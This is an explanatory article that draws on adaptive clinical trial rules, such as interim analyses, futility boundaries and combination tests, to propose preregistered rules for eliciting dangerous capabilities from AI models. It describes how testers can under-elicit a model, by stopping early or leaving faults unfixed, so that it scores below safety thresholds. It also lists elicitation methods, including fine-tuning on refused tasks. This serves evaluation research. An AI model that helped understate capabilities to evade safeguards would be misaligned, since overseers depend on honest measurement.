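# Adaptive clinical trials as a model for preregistering AI capability tests

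## What are adaptive trials and capability elicitation?

An adaptive clinical trial tests a medical treatment under a design that the organisers may change during the trial, but only in ways they set out before it began. They may drop a dose that seems to do little, or recruit more patients than they first intended. Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to show the most it can do. Developers and governments use it to find out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network, because a model that fails at first sometimes succeeds once testers give it better instructions or tools. In both fields, people alter a study after seeing some of its results. Medical statisticians have worked for decades on how to do that without drawing false conclusions. Drug regulators expect a written rule for such changes, but AI testers usually make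 them without one.

### Fixed and adaptive trials

In an ordinary drug trial, the company that developed the drug (the sponsor) pays for the trial and gains if it shows that the drug works. Investigators randomly assign patients to two or more groups, called arms. One arm receives the drug, and the control arm receives a placebo or an existing treatment. Randomisation tends to make the arms alike in age, severity of illness and anything else that might affect the outcome, including things nobody thought to measure, so a difference in outcomes between the arms is probably due to the drug. Where possible, neither the patients nor the staff know who is receiving which treatment.

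The investigators also choose one main outcome by which to judge the trial, the primary endpoint, and they have to define it narrowly. "Mortality" is too vague, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), because investigators might count the patients alive on a fixed date or compare survival over a whole period. A statistician then calculates the sample size from the difference that the trial should be able to detect, how much patients vary, and the risk of error that the sponsor will accept. A Type I error is concluding that a drug works when it does not, and a Type II error is failing to detect a drug that does work. By convention the Type I risk is 5 percent or less, including 2.5 percent for wrongly declaring the drug better than the control, and the Type II risk is 10 to 20 percent.

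All of this goes into a protocol before the trial begins, along with the main features of the analysis. The technical details may go into a separate analysis plan, which the statisticians finish before they learn which patients received which treatment. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Pallmann, Bedding and colleagues, 2018) reduces the procedure to three steps (design, conduct, analyse) and calls it straightforward but inflexible. The inflexibility is a problem because the sample size is based on guesses. If patients vary more than the statistician assumed, the trial may be too small to detect a real effect, and the investigators can't correct this partway through.

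FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the design" based on data accumulating from the trial's own patients. "Prospectively planned" means that the investigators specify the details before anyone compares the arms, and in nearly all cases before the trial starts. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) is the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. Its draft guideline, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is slightly stricter and requires the possible changes to be in the protocol before the trial starts. This excludes changes that a monitoring committee proposes after a surprising result and changes based entirely on news from outside the trial.

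An interim analysis is any examination of the data while the trial is running. In 1998 the FDA limited the term to comparisons between the arms, but in 2019 it widened the definition to include, for example, a check on how much patients vary with all the arms pooled. An adaptation rule is a written statement of which interim result leads to which change. Pallmann and colleagues describe a trial of telmisartan, a drug that might reduce insulin resistance in people with HIV, in which the investigators looked at the results halfway through, dropped the two lower doses of three and continued with the highest. Planners commonly test such rules in computer simulations before the first participant enrols, according to *Key design considerations for adaptive clinical trials* (Thorlund, Haggstrom and colleagues, 2018).

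The reason for so much caution is that looking at data early can mislead, even when everyone is honest. Suppose that a drug does nothing. Halfway through the trial the statisticians compare the arms at the usual 2.5 percent level. If the drug passes, the sponsor stops and claims success; if it fails, the trial goes on and they test again with all the patients. The useless drug now has two chances to pass by luck:

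P(Type I error) = P(pass at halfway) + P(fail at halfway, pass at the end)

The first term is 2.5 percent and the second is greater than zero, so the total must exceed 2.5 percent. It is about 4 percent. It would be nearly 5 percent if the two tests were independent, but half of the patients in the final test were also in the earlier one. Further looks at the data raise the total again.

The same thing happens even without an extra test. The FDA describes a trial in which investigators check halfway whether the drug seems to work better in all patients or in a subgroup, continue with whichever looks better, and include the early data in the final analysis. Part of the chosen group's apparent advantage was luck, and reusing the early data carries that luck into the final result. According to the ICH, enlarging a trial because of the effect seen so far, then analysing it as if its size had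 been fixed from the start, can more than double the Type I error. Statisticians have corrections for these cases, but most of them depend on knowing beforehand what the investigators were going to do.

How strict a trial has to be depends on its purpose. A confirmatory trial is meant to support approval of a drug, so the investigators state a hypothesis in advance and test it at the end. Exploratory trials come earlier and help investigators decide which dose, patients and endpoint to study in a confirmatory trial. Investigators may change an exploratory trial as results come in, and may even choose the hypothesis after seeing the data, but the FDA does not accept exploratory trials as formal proof that a drug works. Adaptive designs are most contentious in confirmatory trials because they add exploration, such as finding out which of two doses is better, to a study that has to prove the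 drug works. The ICH concedes that these aims can be in tension and advises sponsors to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in confirmatory trials.

### Testing a model for a dangerous ability

Dangerous capability tests estimate whether a model has abilities that could lead to catastrophic harm. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), they make up a large part of the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Testers give a model a set of tasks and compare its score with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. Hypothetically, testers might give a model 100 exercises in breaking into practice networks, after the developer has set the threshold at 50 successes.

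Suppose that the model solves 10. That may be all it can do, or it may be all it can do with the set-up that it had. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, lists several things that testers can add after training in AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, and developers commonly add fine-tuning:

- Prompts that get the model to plan before it acts, or to split a task into smaller ones.
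- Tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter (which runs code that the model writes) or access to the internet.
- Several attempts, with the best one kept. If a model solves a task in 20 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent.
- An agent scaffold. Scaffolding is the prompts, tools, memory and control code placed around a model so that it can work on a task. A simple scaffold is a loop: the model proposes a command, a program executes it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next command.
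- Several copies of the model that criticise one another's answers.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, for instance of good tool use, or of tasks that the model would otherwise refuse.

The Institute cites research that equates the gains these additions can bring with a five- to twentyfold increase in the computation used for training.

A model can fail a test because of a fault in the testing software. For example, the program that gives the model each exercise might have a limit on message length and silently cut off the end of long instructions, including the name of the file to retrieve. The model would then search at random, submit the wrong file and score zero on every long exercise. A tester who reads the transcripts may find the fault in minutes, and repairing it would raise the score without changing the model. If the model had instead received the full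 instructions and misunderstood how the network's encryption worked, the zero would be evidence about its ability. A tester who reports the first kind of zero as if it were the second has under-elicited, meaning that she tried too little and so reported a lower capability than the model has.

Testers can also err in the other direction. If they refine their prompts on the same tasks they later report, they may end up with a set-up that suits only those tasks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, therefore recommends that testers develop their set-up on one portion of the tasks, typically 70 to 80 percent, and keep the rest unseen until the final measurement. NAAIMES also points out that elicitation does not always aim at a model's upper limit, since someone choosing a customer-service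 product wants to know how it will normally perform. In a dangerous capability test, the upper limit is usually what matters, because people who might misuse a model will not stop at the first prompt that fails.

### A fixed protocol or a free hand

Testers could fix the whole protocol before they start, as in an ordinary drug trial, and give every model the same prompts, tools and number of attempts. This would make the scores comparable and prevent anyone from skewing them afterwards. But a prompt that works badly on a particular model is a poor guide to what that model could do with a suitable one, as NAAIMES acknowledges. In the example above, a fully fixed protocol would have forced the tester to leave the instructions cut off and report a score she knew was too low.

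Leaving the testers free to change anything solves that problem and creates two others. One is that they are also free to stop early. A drug's sponsor gains from a positive result, but an AI developer gains from a low score on a dangerous capability test, since a low score means no new safeguards and no delay. The developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, if nobody tries the next tool. A team that tested three prompts in an afternoon and a team that spent three months on scaffolding and fine-tuning can both report that the model fell below the threshold, and a reader may not be able to tell the two apart. General promises of effort do not help much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating its models, but finds no justification there that the effort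 would match what an attacker might put in.

The other problem is selection. Running a model again with different wording takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try many versions of a test and report the one she likes without mentioning the rest. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by choosing which combinations to report. Vaccaro studied behavioural experiments, and she considers conventional benchmarks less exposed because their tasks and scoring are standard. Capability tests with heavy elicitation seem to fall in between,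 because the tasks may be fixed but researchers still choose the prompts, the scaffold and the number of attempts.

Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means recording a study's plan, including its analysis, before seeing the data. NAAIMES already considers it best practice for AI evaluations. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, preregistered the finished protocol on March 25, 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. Only the run on the first of these, Grok 4.20, counted as confirmatory. Nobody could have tuned the protocol to models that did not yet exist. However, a fixed protocol like this one is a good way to test whether a result repeats but a poor way to find a model's upper limit, because a new model may need a different scaffold.

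Adaptive trials suggest a middle way, which is to preregister the rules for changing the test as well. Before the test, the tester would write down what would require her to keep going. To use illustrative figures, she might commit to repairing the set-up and running again if more than one in ten failures on the development tasks comes from a fault outside the model. She might also commit to another round of prompting or fine-tuning whenever the last one raised the score by at least five points, and to stopping after two rounds without such a gain. She could still change her prompts and tools, and a reader could check whether she had stopped where she said she would. The planners of a drug trial can normally list the possible changes in advance, such as dropping a certain dose or adding a set number of patients. But a tester seldom knows which prompt or tool will help, so her rule would have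 to specify how long she keeps trying and leave open much of what she tries.

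## What do the FDA and EMA let a trial change midway?

Drug regulators accept a fairly short list of changes. A sponsor may plan to stop a trial early, enlarge it, drop some doses, recruit a narrower group of patients, or change the proportion of patients assigned to each arm. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, agree on most of this list. They have differed more over how much justification they require before a sponsor makes one of these changes.

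### From the EMA's paper to the ICH draft

In October 2007, the EMA's *Reflection Paper on Methodological Issues in Confirmatory Clinical Trials Planned with an Adaptive Design* accepted adaptations in confirmatory trials if the sponsor met three conditions. The sponsor had to use a statistical method that controlled the Type I error, be able to estimate the drug's effect correctly, and plan how to check whether the results from before and after the change agreed. The third condition is there because, if a drug looks much better in patients who joined after the interim analysis than in those who joined before it, something else about the trial may have changed besides the planned adaptation. For example, doctors may have guessed the interim result and begun to enrol healthier patients.

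The EMA warned sponsors not to treat adaptive designs as a substitute for rigorous planning, and considered them best suited to situations where an ordinary trial would be difficult. If a sponsor wanted to recalculate the sample size more than once, the EMA saw this as a possible sign that the sponsor did not understand the conditions of its trial. It also saw little room for changing the primary endpoint.

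By 2019 the FDA was more welcoming. Its guidance listed the advantages of adaptive designs early on, including some that aren't statistical. Sponsors might be more willing to commit to a trial they can alter, and patients might be more willing to join one that gives more people the treatment that seems to be working. The guidance also had a separate section on changing endpoints. But the FDA warned that planning takes longer, and that a design that needs fewer patients on average may need more than a fixed trial in the worst case.

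Neither document is law. The FDA notes that "should" in its guidance means something is recommended but not required. Bretz, Rantell and Koch explain in their presentation *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* that EU applicants must take the EMA's scientific guidelines into account. A sponsor may therefore depart from either document but should expect to explain why.

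The ICH's concept paper for a common guideline, E20, dates from November 2019, and Bretz and colleagues link to it in their presentation. ICH members endorsed the draft guideline for consultation on 25 June 2025. It does not seem to be final yet. In May 2026 the FDA's website still listed the draft as "Not for implementation". The ICH Assembly, which adopts final guidelines, met the next month and adopted only an annex on clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). In November 2026 it adopted a guideline on testing the stability of drugs "among other things", according to GMP Publishing's *ICH* news item. The item doesn't list the others, so E20's status after that meeting is unclear.

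The draft is closer in spirit to the EMA's paper than to the FDA's guidance. It calls for a "clear and compelling justification" for adapting at all, and has no section on changing the endpoint. The regulators have not settled a disagreement over Bayesian methods, which start from a probability judgement made before the trial and update it as the data arrive. A footnote to the draft says the section on these methods is "not fully harmonized". The FDA already cites a Bayesian trial, PREVAIL II, which tested the drug ZMapp against Ebola. The trial allowed an interim analysis after every two patients, but no action could follow until each group had at least 12. In August 2026 the EMA was still inviting examples of where Bayesian methods would be suitable, on its web page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*.

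### The changes, with trials that planned them

The oldest and least controversial change is stopping early. PARADIGM-HF compared LCZ696, a combination of two drugs for chronic heart failure, with the existing drug enalapril. The investigators counted deaths from cardiovascular causes and hospital admissions for heart failure, and planned interim analyses after one-third, one-half and two-thirds of the events they expected to need. At each analysis, they could stop the trial if the advantage of LCZ696 had crossed a boundary set beforehand. It had done so by the third, and they stopped.

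Even when stopping a trial early leads to the right conclusion, the estimate of the effect will on average be too high unless investigators adjust it. This is because they stop when the results are unusually good. They also have fewer patients, followed for a shorter time, in whom to notice side effects. The ICH therefore limits how early an interim analysis should come, and doubts that some trials, such as those of preventive vaccines, should have one. Because data continue to arrive during the interim analysis, the ICH wants the sponsor to report results with and without the late data.

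A sponsor may also change the sample size. In a trial of eliprodil for severe head injury, the investigators classified each patient's condition after six months into one of three categories. The sample size depended on what proportion of placebo patients would end up in each category, which they did not know. They planned to re-estimate these proportions partway through with all the patients pooled, so that nobody would see whether those on eliprodil were doing better. They raised the sample size from 400 to 450.

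Pooling the data keeps analysts from enlarging a trial in response to a promising result, because they cannot tell the arms apart. The ICH recommends it whenever the uncertainty concerns something other than the drug's effect, such as how much patients vary. Even with pooling, the usual analysis can produce too many false positives if the trial aims to show that a drug is no worse than an existing one. Enlarging a trial because of the effect itself is riskier, and it creates a clinical problem as well as a statistical one, since even a tiny benefit becomes statistically significant with enough patients. A sponsor who planned for a large effect and then doubled the trial might prove only that the drug has an effect too small to be worth the side effects. The ICH therefore asks sponsors to decide beforehand how small an effect would still matter to patients.

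The FDA's example of dropping doses is a trial of a vaccine against nine types of human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Investigators randomly assigned participants to one of three formulations of the vaccine or to an existing vaccine against four types. After an interim analysis, they took one formulation into the second stage to test its safety and effectiveness, so they could choose a dose and confirm it in the same trial. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial, compared several treatments with a single control group, and investigators could drop treatments that were doing poorly at repeated interim analyses. Sharing the control group meant the trial needed fewer patients than separate trials, each with its own control group, would have.

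Adaptive enrichment means restricting later enrolment to a subgroup after an interim analysis, by a rule set in advance. The TAPPAS trial, which had such a rule, compared the drug pazopanib with and without the antibody TRC105 in patients with angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of the blood vessels. Earlier results had suggested that tumours in the skin might respond better than tumours elsewhere. Depending on the interim result, the investigators could go on as planned, recruit more patients of both kinds, or recruit only patients with skin tumours. In 2019 the interim analysis showed no sign of a benefit, and the sponsor ended the trial. The median time to disease progression was a little over four months in both groups. The investigators never used the enrichment rule, but it had to be in the plan because they could not know beforehand which option they would need.

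A trial that enrolls everyone may miss the effect of a drug that works only in a subgroup, but narrowing the trial to that subgroup too soon, a step called enrichment, will deny the drug to other people it would have helped. The ICH therefore wants a reason, from earlier trials or from biology, to suspect that the subgroup responds differently. If the trial continues in all patients, the sponsor also has to say what result in the patients outside the subgroup would justify treating them.

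The last change on the list is to the odds of receiving each treatment. Under response-adaptive randomisation, a new patient is more likely to join the arm that has done better so far. This may give more patients the better treatment, but it can also make a useless drug look good if the kind of patients enrolled changes during the trial. If early patients are sicker than later ones and more likely to be put in the control arm, the drug arm will contain healthier people and have better outcomes even if the drug does nothing. The ICH does not forbid the method, but advises changing the odds only once or a few times and analysing each stage separately before combining them.

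### What the sponsor must write down first

Before a confirmatory trial starts, the ICH wants a plan that covers more than the possible changes. The table lists the plan's main contents, illustrated with an invented trial of a drug for high blood pressure.

| What the sponsor has to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Why the trial should adapt at all | Earlier trials left two doses that look equally good |
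| What may change | One of the two doses may go; nothing else may change |
| Number and timing of interim analyses | One, when 300 of the 600 patients have finished 12 weeks of treatment |
| The anticipated rule | Keep the dose with the larger fall in blood pressure |
| The analysis | A test that combines the two stages with weights fixed in advance, and a method for correcting the estimated effect |
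| Who sees the results and decides | An independent committee, which tells the sponsor only which dose to keep |
| How the design performs in simulation | How often it picks the better dose, and how often it approves a useless drug |

If the sponsor may change the size of the trial, the rule should include a minimum and a maximum size and, for instance, the formula for calculating the new size from the interim result. If the sponsor may choose between doses or groups of patients, it must define every candidate estimand beforehand. An estimand is a precise statement of the quantity a study sets out to estimate, such as the average difference in blood pressure after 12 weeks between all patients assigned to the higher dose and all those assigned to placebo. At the interim analysis, the sponsor can then choose only among the estimands it has already defined.

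To simulate an adaptive trial, a statistician programs the whole design, including the adaptation rule, and runs it many times on imaginary patients. To find the Type I error, she sets the drug's effect to zero and counts how often the simulated trial succeeds. The ICH suggests 100,000 or more runs for this. If the true rate is 2.5 percent, an estimate from 1,000 runs will typically be off by about half a percentage point, too much for a regulator who needs to tell 2.5 percent from 3. With 100,000 runs, the typical error falls to 0.05 points. She then repeats the simulations under other assumptions, such as more patients dropping out, and compares the design with a simpler one, usually a trial that does not adapt. Nobody can simulate every case in which the drug has no effect, so the ICH asks for further justification when a sponsor's claim about the Type I error depends on simulation.

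Pharmaceutical companies object to the first item in the table. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they praised the draft guideline overall but complained to the EMA that justifying an adaptive design appeared to take more effort than justifying an ordinary one. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations, whose members run trials for drug companies, was also positive. In comments the EMA published, it called the lack of an international guideline a hurdle for innovative research.

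The companies have a point, because a fixed trial also rests on guesses, and a sponsor who guessed the sample size badly may waste several hundred patients' time without ever having had to defend the decision not to adapt. But the demand is less lopsided than it sounds, because the ICH wants a comparison of designs, which will sometimes favor the adaptive one. One reason to put the burden on adaptive designs is that a flawed adaptive trial may let a useless drug pass, whereas a fixed trial that is too small usually makes a good drug fail, which costs the sponsor money.

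The ICH is firmer about the number of changes. It advises sponsors to keep adaptations few and simple, and to consider running more exploratory trials before proposing several adaptations in a confirmatory one. Choosing between two doses partway through is acceptable if an earlier trial compared a wider range and left two good candidates. Without that earlier trial, both doses may be wrong, and no rule for choosing between them will help. Part of the ICH's concern is that people need time to think between trials. A sponsor who combines three studies into one loses the months in which someone might have read the first results and noticed that the programme was heading the wrong way.

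### When a sponsor may ignore its own rule

Regulators usually don't require a sponsor to follow its adaptation rule exactly. The ICH always wants a clear description of the *anticipated* rule, and generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the sponsor departs from it.

Futility rules, which tell investigators to stop a trial because the drug is unlikely to succeed, can be binding or non-binding. Investigators must follow a binding rule to keep the Type I error rate within its limit, but they may override a non-binding rule without exceeding that limit. If a trial's final test requires the drug's advantage to be at least 1.96 standard errors (a standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance), a useless drug passes 2.5 percent of the time. Adding a rule that stops the trial halfway unless the advantage is at least one standard error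 lowers the Type I error rate to about 2 percent, because it stops some useless drugs that would have passed the final test by luck.

The sponsor can leave that half a point unused. The stopping rule is then non-binding, because the error rate rises to at most 2.5 percent if the investigators override the rule and continue. Or the sponsor can lower the final threshold to about 1.85 standard errors, which brings the error rate back to 2.5 percent and gives a good drug a better chance of passing. The rule is then binding, because a useless drug passes about 3.2 percent of the time if the investigators override the rule and continue.

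The ICH prefers non-binding futility rules because deciding whether to give up on a drug is seldom mechanical. Investigators may want to weigh side effects, or a benefit on an outcome other than the primary endpoint. The design already allows for the risk of ignoring the rule and continuing the trial. In a capability test, the risk lies in giving up early, so a rule for when to stop trying would have to be stricter than in drug trials.

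The same latitude applies to choosing doses. The ICH describes a hypothetical trial whose sponsor expects no safety problems and plans to keep whichever dose works better. At the interim analysis, the higher dose works only slightly better and has an unexpected side effect, so it would be foolish to follow the rule and keep it. The ICH advises sponsors to state beforehand that they may depart from the rule and to list the sort of factors that might lead them to do so. The FDA's final guidance in 2019 similarly allowed a trial's monitoring committee to deviate from the planned algorithm in its recommendations, according to Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2019).

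A rule for changing the trial is worth writing down even when nobody has to follow it, because the statistician can't simulate the trial without one and the committee needs to know what the sponsor had in mind. In some cases, though, the rule is binding. In a trial that measures how long patients survive, some patients enrolled before the interim analysis will still be alive at that point, and other information about them, such as whether their tumours are shrinking, may help predict how long they will live. If the investigators use that information to decide how to change the trial, they can inflate the Type I error even with methods that normally allow for changes. One remedy is a rule that uses only the primary endpoint and permits no departures. When the validity of the analysis depends on following the rule, the ICH wants this stated in the protocol.

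### Rules for exploratory trials

Regulators allow the most freedom in early trials. In trials that look for a tolerable dose of a cancer drug, for example, investigators choose the dose for each new patient or small group based on what happened to the previous ones. Traditionally, they treat three patients at a dose, go up if none has a severe side effect, treat three more if one does, and stop if two or more do. This method is easy to follow but wastes data, because each decision uses only the results from patients at the current dose.

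John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed an alternative in 1990, the continual reassessment method. The investigators choose a target, say that 25 percent of patients should have a severe side effect, which may be tolerable if the disease is otherwise fatal. They write down a guess at the risk for each dose. Then they link the doses with a simple formula:

risk at a dose = (initial guess for that dose)^θ

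A single number, θ, adjusts all the guesses. A value of 1 leaves them unchanged, a value below 1 raises the estimated risk of every dose, and a value above 1 lowers it. After each result, a computer finds the θ that best fits all the data so far, recalculates the risks, and recommends the dose whose risk is closest to the target.

Suppose that there are five doses and that six patients have received the third. The table shows the estimated risk of a severe side effect, in percent, using invented numbers.

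| Dose | Initial guess | If 2 of 6 have a severe side effect (θ ≈ 0.79) | If 1 of 6 does (θ ≈ 1.29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 19 | 6 |
| 3 | 25 | 33 | 17 |
| 4 | 40 | 48 | 31 |
| 5 | 55 | 62 | 46 |

With two severe side effects, the second dose is closest to 25 percent, so the next patient receives a lower dose. With one, the fourth dose is closest, so the next patient receives a higher one. In the original version, the initial guesses also carry some weight, which keeps the first few patients from swinging the estimates too far. Investigators usually add safeguards, such as never skipping an untried dose.

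The investigators write down in advance how they will decide, and the method gives a recommendation for any series of results, so they don't have to list a response to each one. This is closer to what an AI tester needs than a rule for dropping one of two doses. But the method works because a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one, which makes a result at one dose informative about the others. Prompts and tools have no such order, so a failure with one scaffold may provide very little information about the next.

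In practice doctors may hold the dose below what the computer recommends because they see side effects that are worrying but too mild to count towards the formula. For this reason the ICH accepts that the protocol of an exploratory trial may describe general principles for adapting instead of a specific rule. It also accepts more adaptations in such trials, and more involvement by the sponsor in interim decisions, since choosing a dose may need the judgement of several kinds of specialist.

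The ICH can allow this freedom in an exploratory trial because one or more separate trials will usually check its findings on new patients and under stricter rules. AI testers who adjusted their prompts and tools under general principles would need a similar check. The nearest equivalent is a final measurement on held-out tasks, with the set-up frozen before anyone runs them.

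## How can a trial change course and keep its error rate?

A trial can change course and keep its Type I error rate at 2.5 percent if its statisticians decide beforehand how they will combine the data from before and after the change. They don't need to decide in advance what the change will be. An ordinary analysis doesn't guarantee that rate, because it treats the final sample as if nobody had looked at the data before the trial ended.

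### How an ordinary analysis goes wrong

Statisticians often write Z for the drug's advantage measured in standard errors, and the usual test requires a Z of at least 1.96. Testing a useless drug at that level both halfway and at the end, as in the earlier example, raises the Type I error to 4.2 percent. Five evenly spaced looks raise it to about 7 percent, and twenty to about 12 percent. Companies have the same problem with A/B tests, in which they show each user one of two versions of something, such as a web page. In the simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, two looks raised an intended error rate of 5 percent to above 8 percent, and four looks raised it to above 11 percent.

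Choosing the sample size from the interim result can raise the error rate more, even though there is only one final test. Suppose a trial has enrolled 100 patients and plans to enrol another 100. The sponsor sees the interim Z, picks a new size for the second stage, pools all the patients and tests against the usual threshold of 1.96. The table shows how often a useless drug would pass, given the interim result.

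| Interim Z | Chance of passing with 100 more patients | Size of second stage that most favours the sponsor | Chance of passing with that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.01% | As large as possible | Nearly 2.5% |
| 0 | 0.3% | As large as possible | Nearly 2.5% |
| 1 | 3.8% | About 280 | 4.6% |
| 1.8 | 17% | About 20 | 22% |

After a bad start, the sponsor can enrol so many new patients that the early ones hardly matter, which amounts to starting again. After a good start, it can add just a few, so that the early luck still counts. The statisticians Proschan and Hunsberger worked out in 1995 what would happen if a sponsor always picked the most favourable size:

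Type I error = 0.025 + ¼ e^(−1.96²/2) ≈ 0.062

This result is behind the FDA's warning that such changes can more than double the error rate. The FDA adds that halving the significance level, the usual crude correction for two analyses, would not be enough. By the same formula, the error rate would still be about 3.3 percent.

The maximum error rate rises as the sponsor gets more freedom to change the trial. Graf, Bauer and colleagues (2014) report in *Maximum type 1 error rate inflation in multiarmed clinical trials* that it can reach 10.6 percent if the sponsor can also change the proportion of patients in each arm. It can reach 17 percent with two doses if both are kept to the end and there is no correction for testing two. These figures assume that the sponsor has unlimited patients and always makes the change that raises the error rate most. Graf and colleagues concede that hardly anyone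 would run a trial without limits on its size.

Some enlargements do not raise the false positive rate. In the example, once the interim Z is above about 1.39, the size that most favours the sponsor is below 100, so enrolling more than 100 makes a false positive less likely. An interim Z of 1.39 is also the point at which the trial would have an even chance of success if the trend continued. Broberg (2013), in *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size*, cites a proof that enlarging a trial is safe above that point and discusses how far below it a sponsor may go. The error rate is protected only if the sponsor makes no change other than enlarging the trial when results are promising. That protection is lost if the sponsor also cuts the trial short after a very good start.

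### Boundaries for stopping early

If the only planned change is to stop early, a trial can keep its error rate by raising the boundary above 1.96 at one or more of the looks. Pocock proposed the same raised boundary at every look. O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls as data accumulate. The table gives standard values for a trial with one look halfway and one at the end. The last two rows compare each design with a fixed trial that has a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect the planners assumed.

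| | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z needed halfway | 1.96 | 2.18 | 2.80 |
| Z needed at the end | 1.96 | 2.18 | 1.98 |
| Type I error | 4.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Largest possible sample | – | 10% larger | 1% larger |
| Average sample if the drug works as assumed | – | 22% smaller | 15% smaller |

Pocock's boundary requires fewer patients on average, but a trial that ends with a Z of 2.1 fails, although it would have passed without the halfway look. With the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, the final test is almost the same as the ordinary one, so the early look barely reduces the trial's chance of passing. A trial that stops early will also have very strong results.

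Both methods require the statisticians to know in advance when the looks will happen, but committees meet when their members are free. Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 with alpha spending (alpha is the usual symbol for the Type I error rate). Before the trial, the statisticians choose a function that sets how much of the 2.5 percent they may have used by the time any given share of the data is in. A simple function lets them use it in proportion to the data. At a look halfway through, they may use 1.25 percent, so the boundary is 2.24. If the committee meets early, with 40 percent of the data, they may use only 1 percent, and the boundary rises to 2.33. They then set the final boundary so that an ineffective drug has a 1.5 percent chance of passing only at the end.

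The schedule can change, but not in response to the results. If a committee sees a Z statistic just short of the boundary and brings the next meeting forward, the error rate rises again. The FDA therefore wants sponsors to base any schedule change on something unrelated to the drug's effect, such as slow enrolment.

### Weights fixed in advance

Boundaries alone don't help a sponsor that wants to choose the sample size after seeing the effect. A pooled analysis gives each stage a weight that depends on its size, so whoever picks the size of the second stage after seeing the first also picks how much the first will count. A combination test removes that choice. The statisticians calculate a separate Z for each stage, using only that stage's patients, and add them with weights they chose before the trial:

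Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

This version is the inverse normal method. Where an analysis yields only p-values (the chance that a useless drug would do at least this well), the statisticians first convert them. Jobjörnsson, Schaak and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs*, write the combined p-value as

p = 1 − Φ(w₁Φ⁻¹(1 − p₁) + w₂Φ⁻¹(1 − p₂))

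where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, such as the Z of a useless drug, falls below x.

Suppose that Z₁ is 1.0, Z₂ is 2.0 and the weights are equal, so each is 1/√2, or about 0.707. The combined Z is 3.0 × 0.707 = 2.12, which exceeds 1.96, so the trial succeeds. The calculation is the same even if the sponsor planned 100 patients for the second stage and then enrolled 300 after seeing the first result. Z₂ is the second stage's advantage divided by its own standard error, so for a useless drug it has the same distribution with 100 patients or 300. The weighted sum therefore has that distribution too, and it exceeds 1.96 in 2.5 percent of trials of a useless drug. As Jobjörnsson and colleagues point out, the sponsor can use any rule to choose the new size, including one based on news from outside the trial.

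The drawback is that later patients count for less. With 300 patients in the second stage and equal weights, each of them has about 58 percent of the influence of a patient in the first. An analysis that treated all 400 alike would give a Z of 2.23 instead of 2.12. Some statisticians dislike this, since two patients with the same outcome should count equally as evidence. The objection is reasonable, but it mostly applies to trials that change a lot. If the second stage ends up the size the sponsor planned, and the weights reflect that plan, the combined Z is the ordinary one. The weights also protect only the test's error rate, so the estimate of a dose's effect will still tend to be too high if investigators kept that dose because it did best.

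### The conditional error principle

A combination test must have its weights set at the start, but investigators sometimes want to redesign a trial whose planners never expected a change. Müller and Schäfer showed how to do this. In the trial above, with 100 patients enrolled, 100 to come and an interim Z of 1.0, a useless drug would pass in 3.8 percent of cases if the design stayed the same. This probability is the trial's conditional error. The sponsor may replace the rest of the trial with any other design that gives a useless drug no more than a 3.8 percent chance of passing. For example, it could enrol 300 more patients or add another interim analysis.

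The redesign cannot raise the overall error rate, because from the interim point on, the new trial is no more likely to pass a useless drug than the original was. If the interim Z had been 0, the new trial could have had at most a 0.3 percent chance of passing a useless drug, so the new patients alone would have had to produce a Z of at least 2.77. If the interim Z had been 1.8, the limit would have been 17 percent. Averaged over all the interim results a useless drug might produce, these limits come to 2.5 percent.

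*Efficient adaptive designs for clinical trials of interventions for COVID-19* (2020) states that the principle works even if the original plan had no interim analysis. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) explains that researchers need to specify the second stage only for the interim result that occurs.

The two methods give the same result in this example. With equal weights and an interim Z of 1.0, the combination test also requires a second-stage Z of at least 1.77, which a useless drug reaches 3.8 percent of the time. The methods can give different results when a trial has several arms and endpoints. In simulations from *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multi Arm, Multiple Endpoint, Two Stage Design* (2025), the conditional error method was more likely to detect real effects in every scenario.

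### Trials without a planned end

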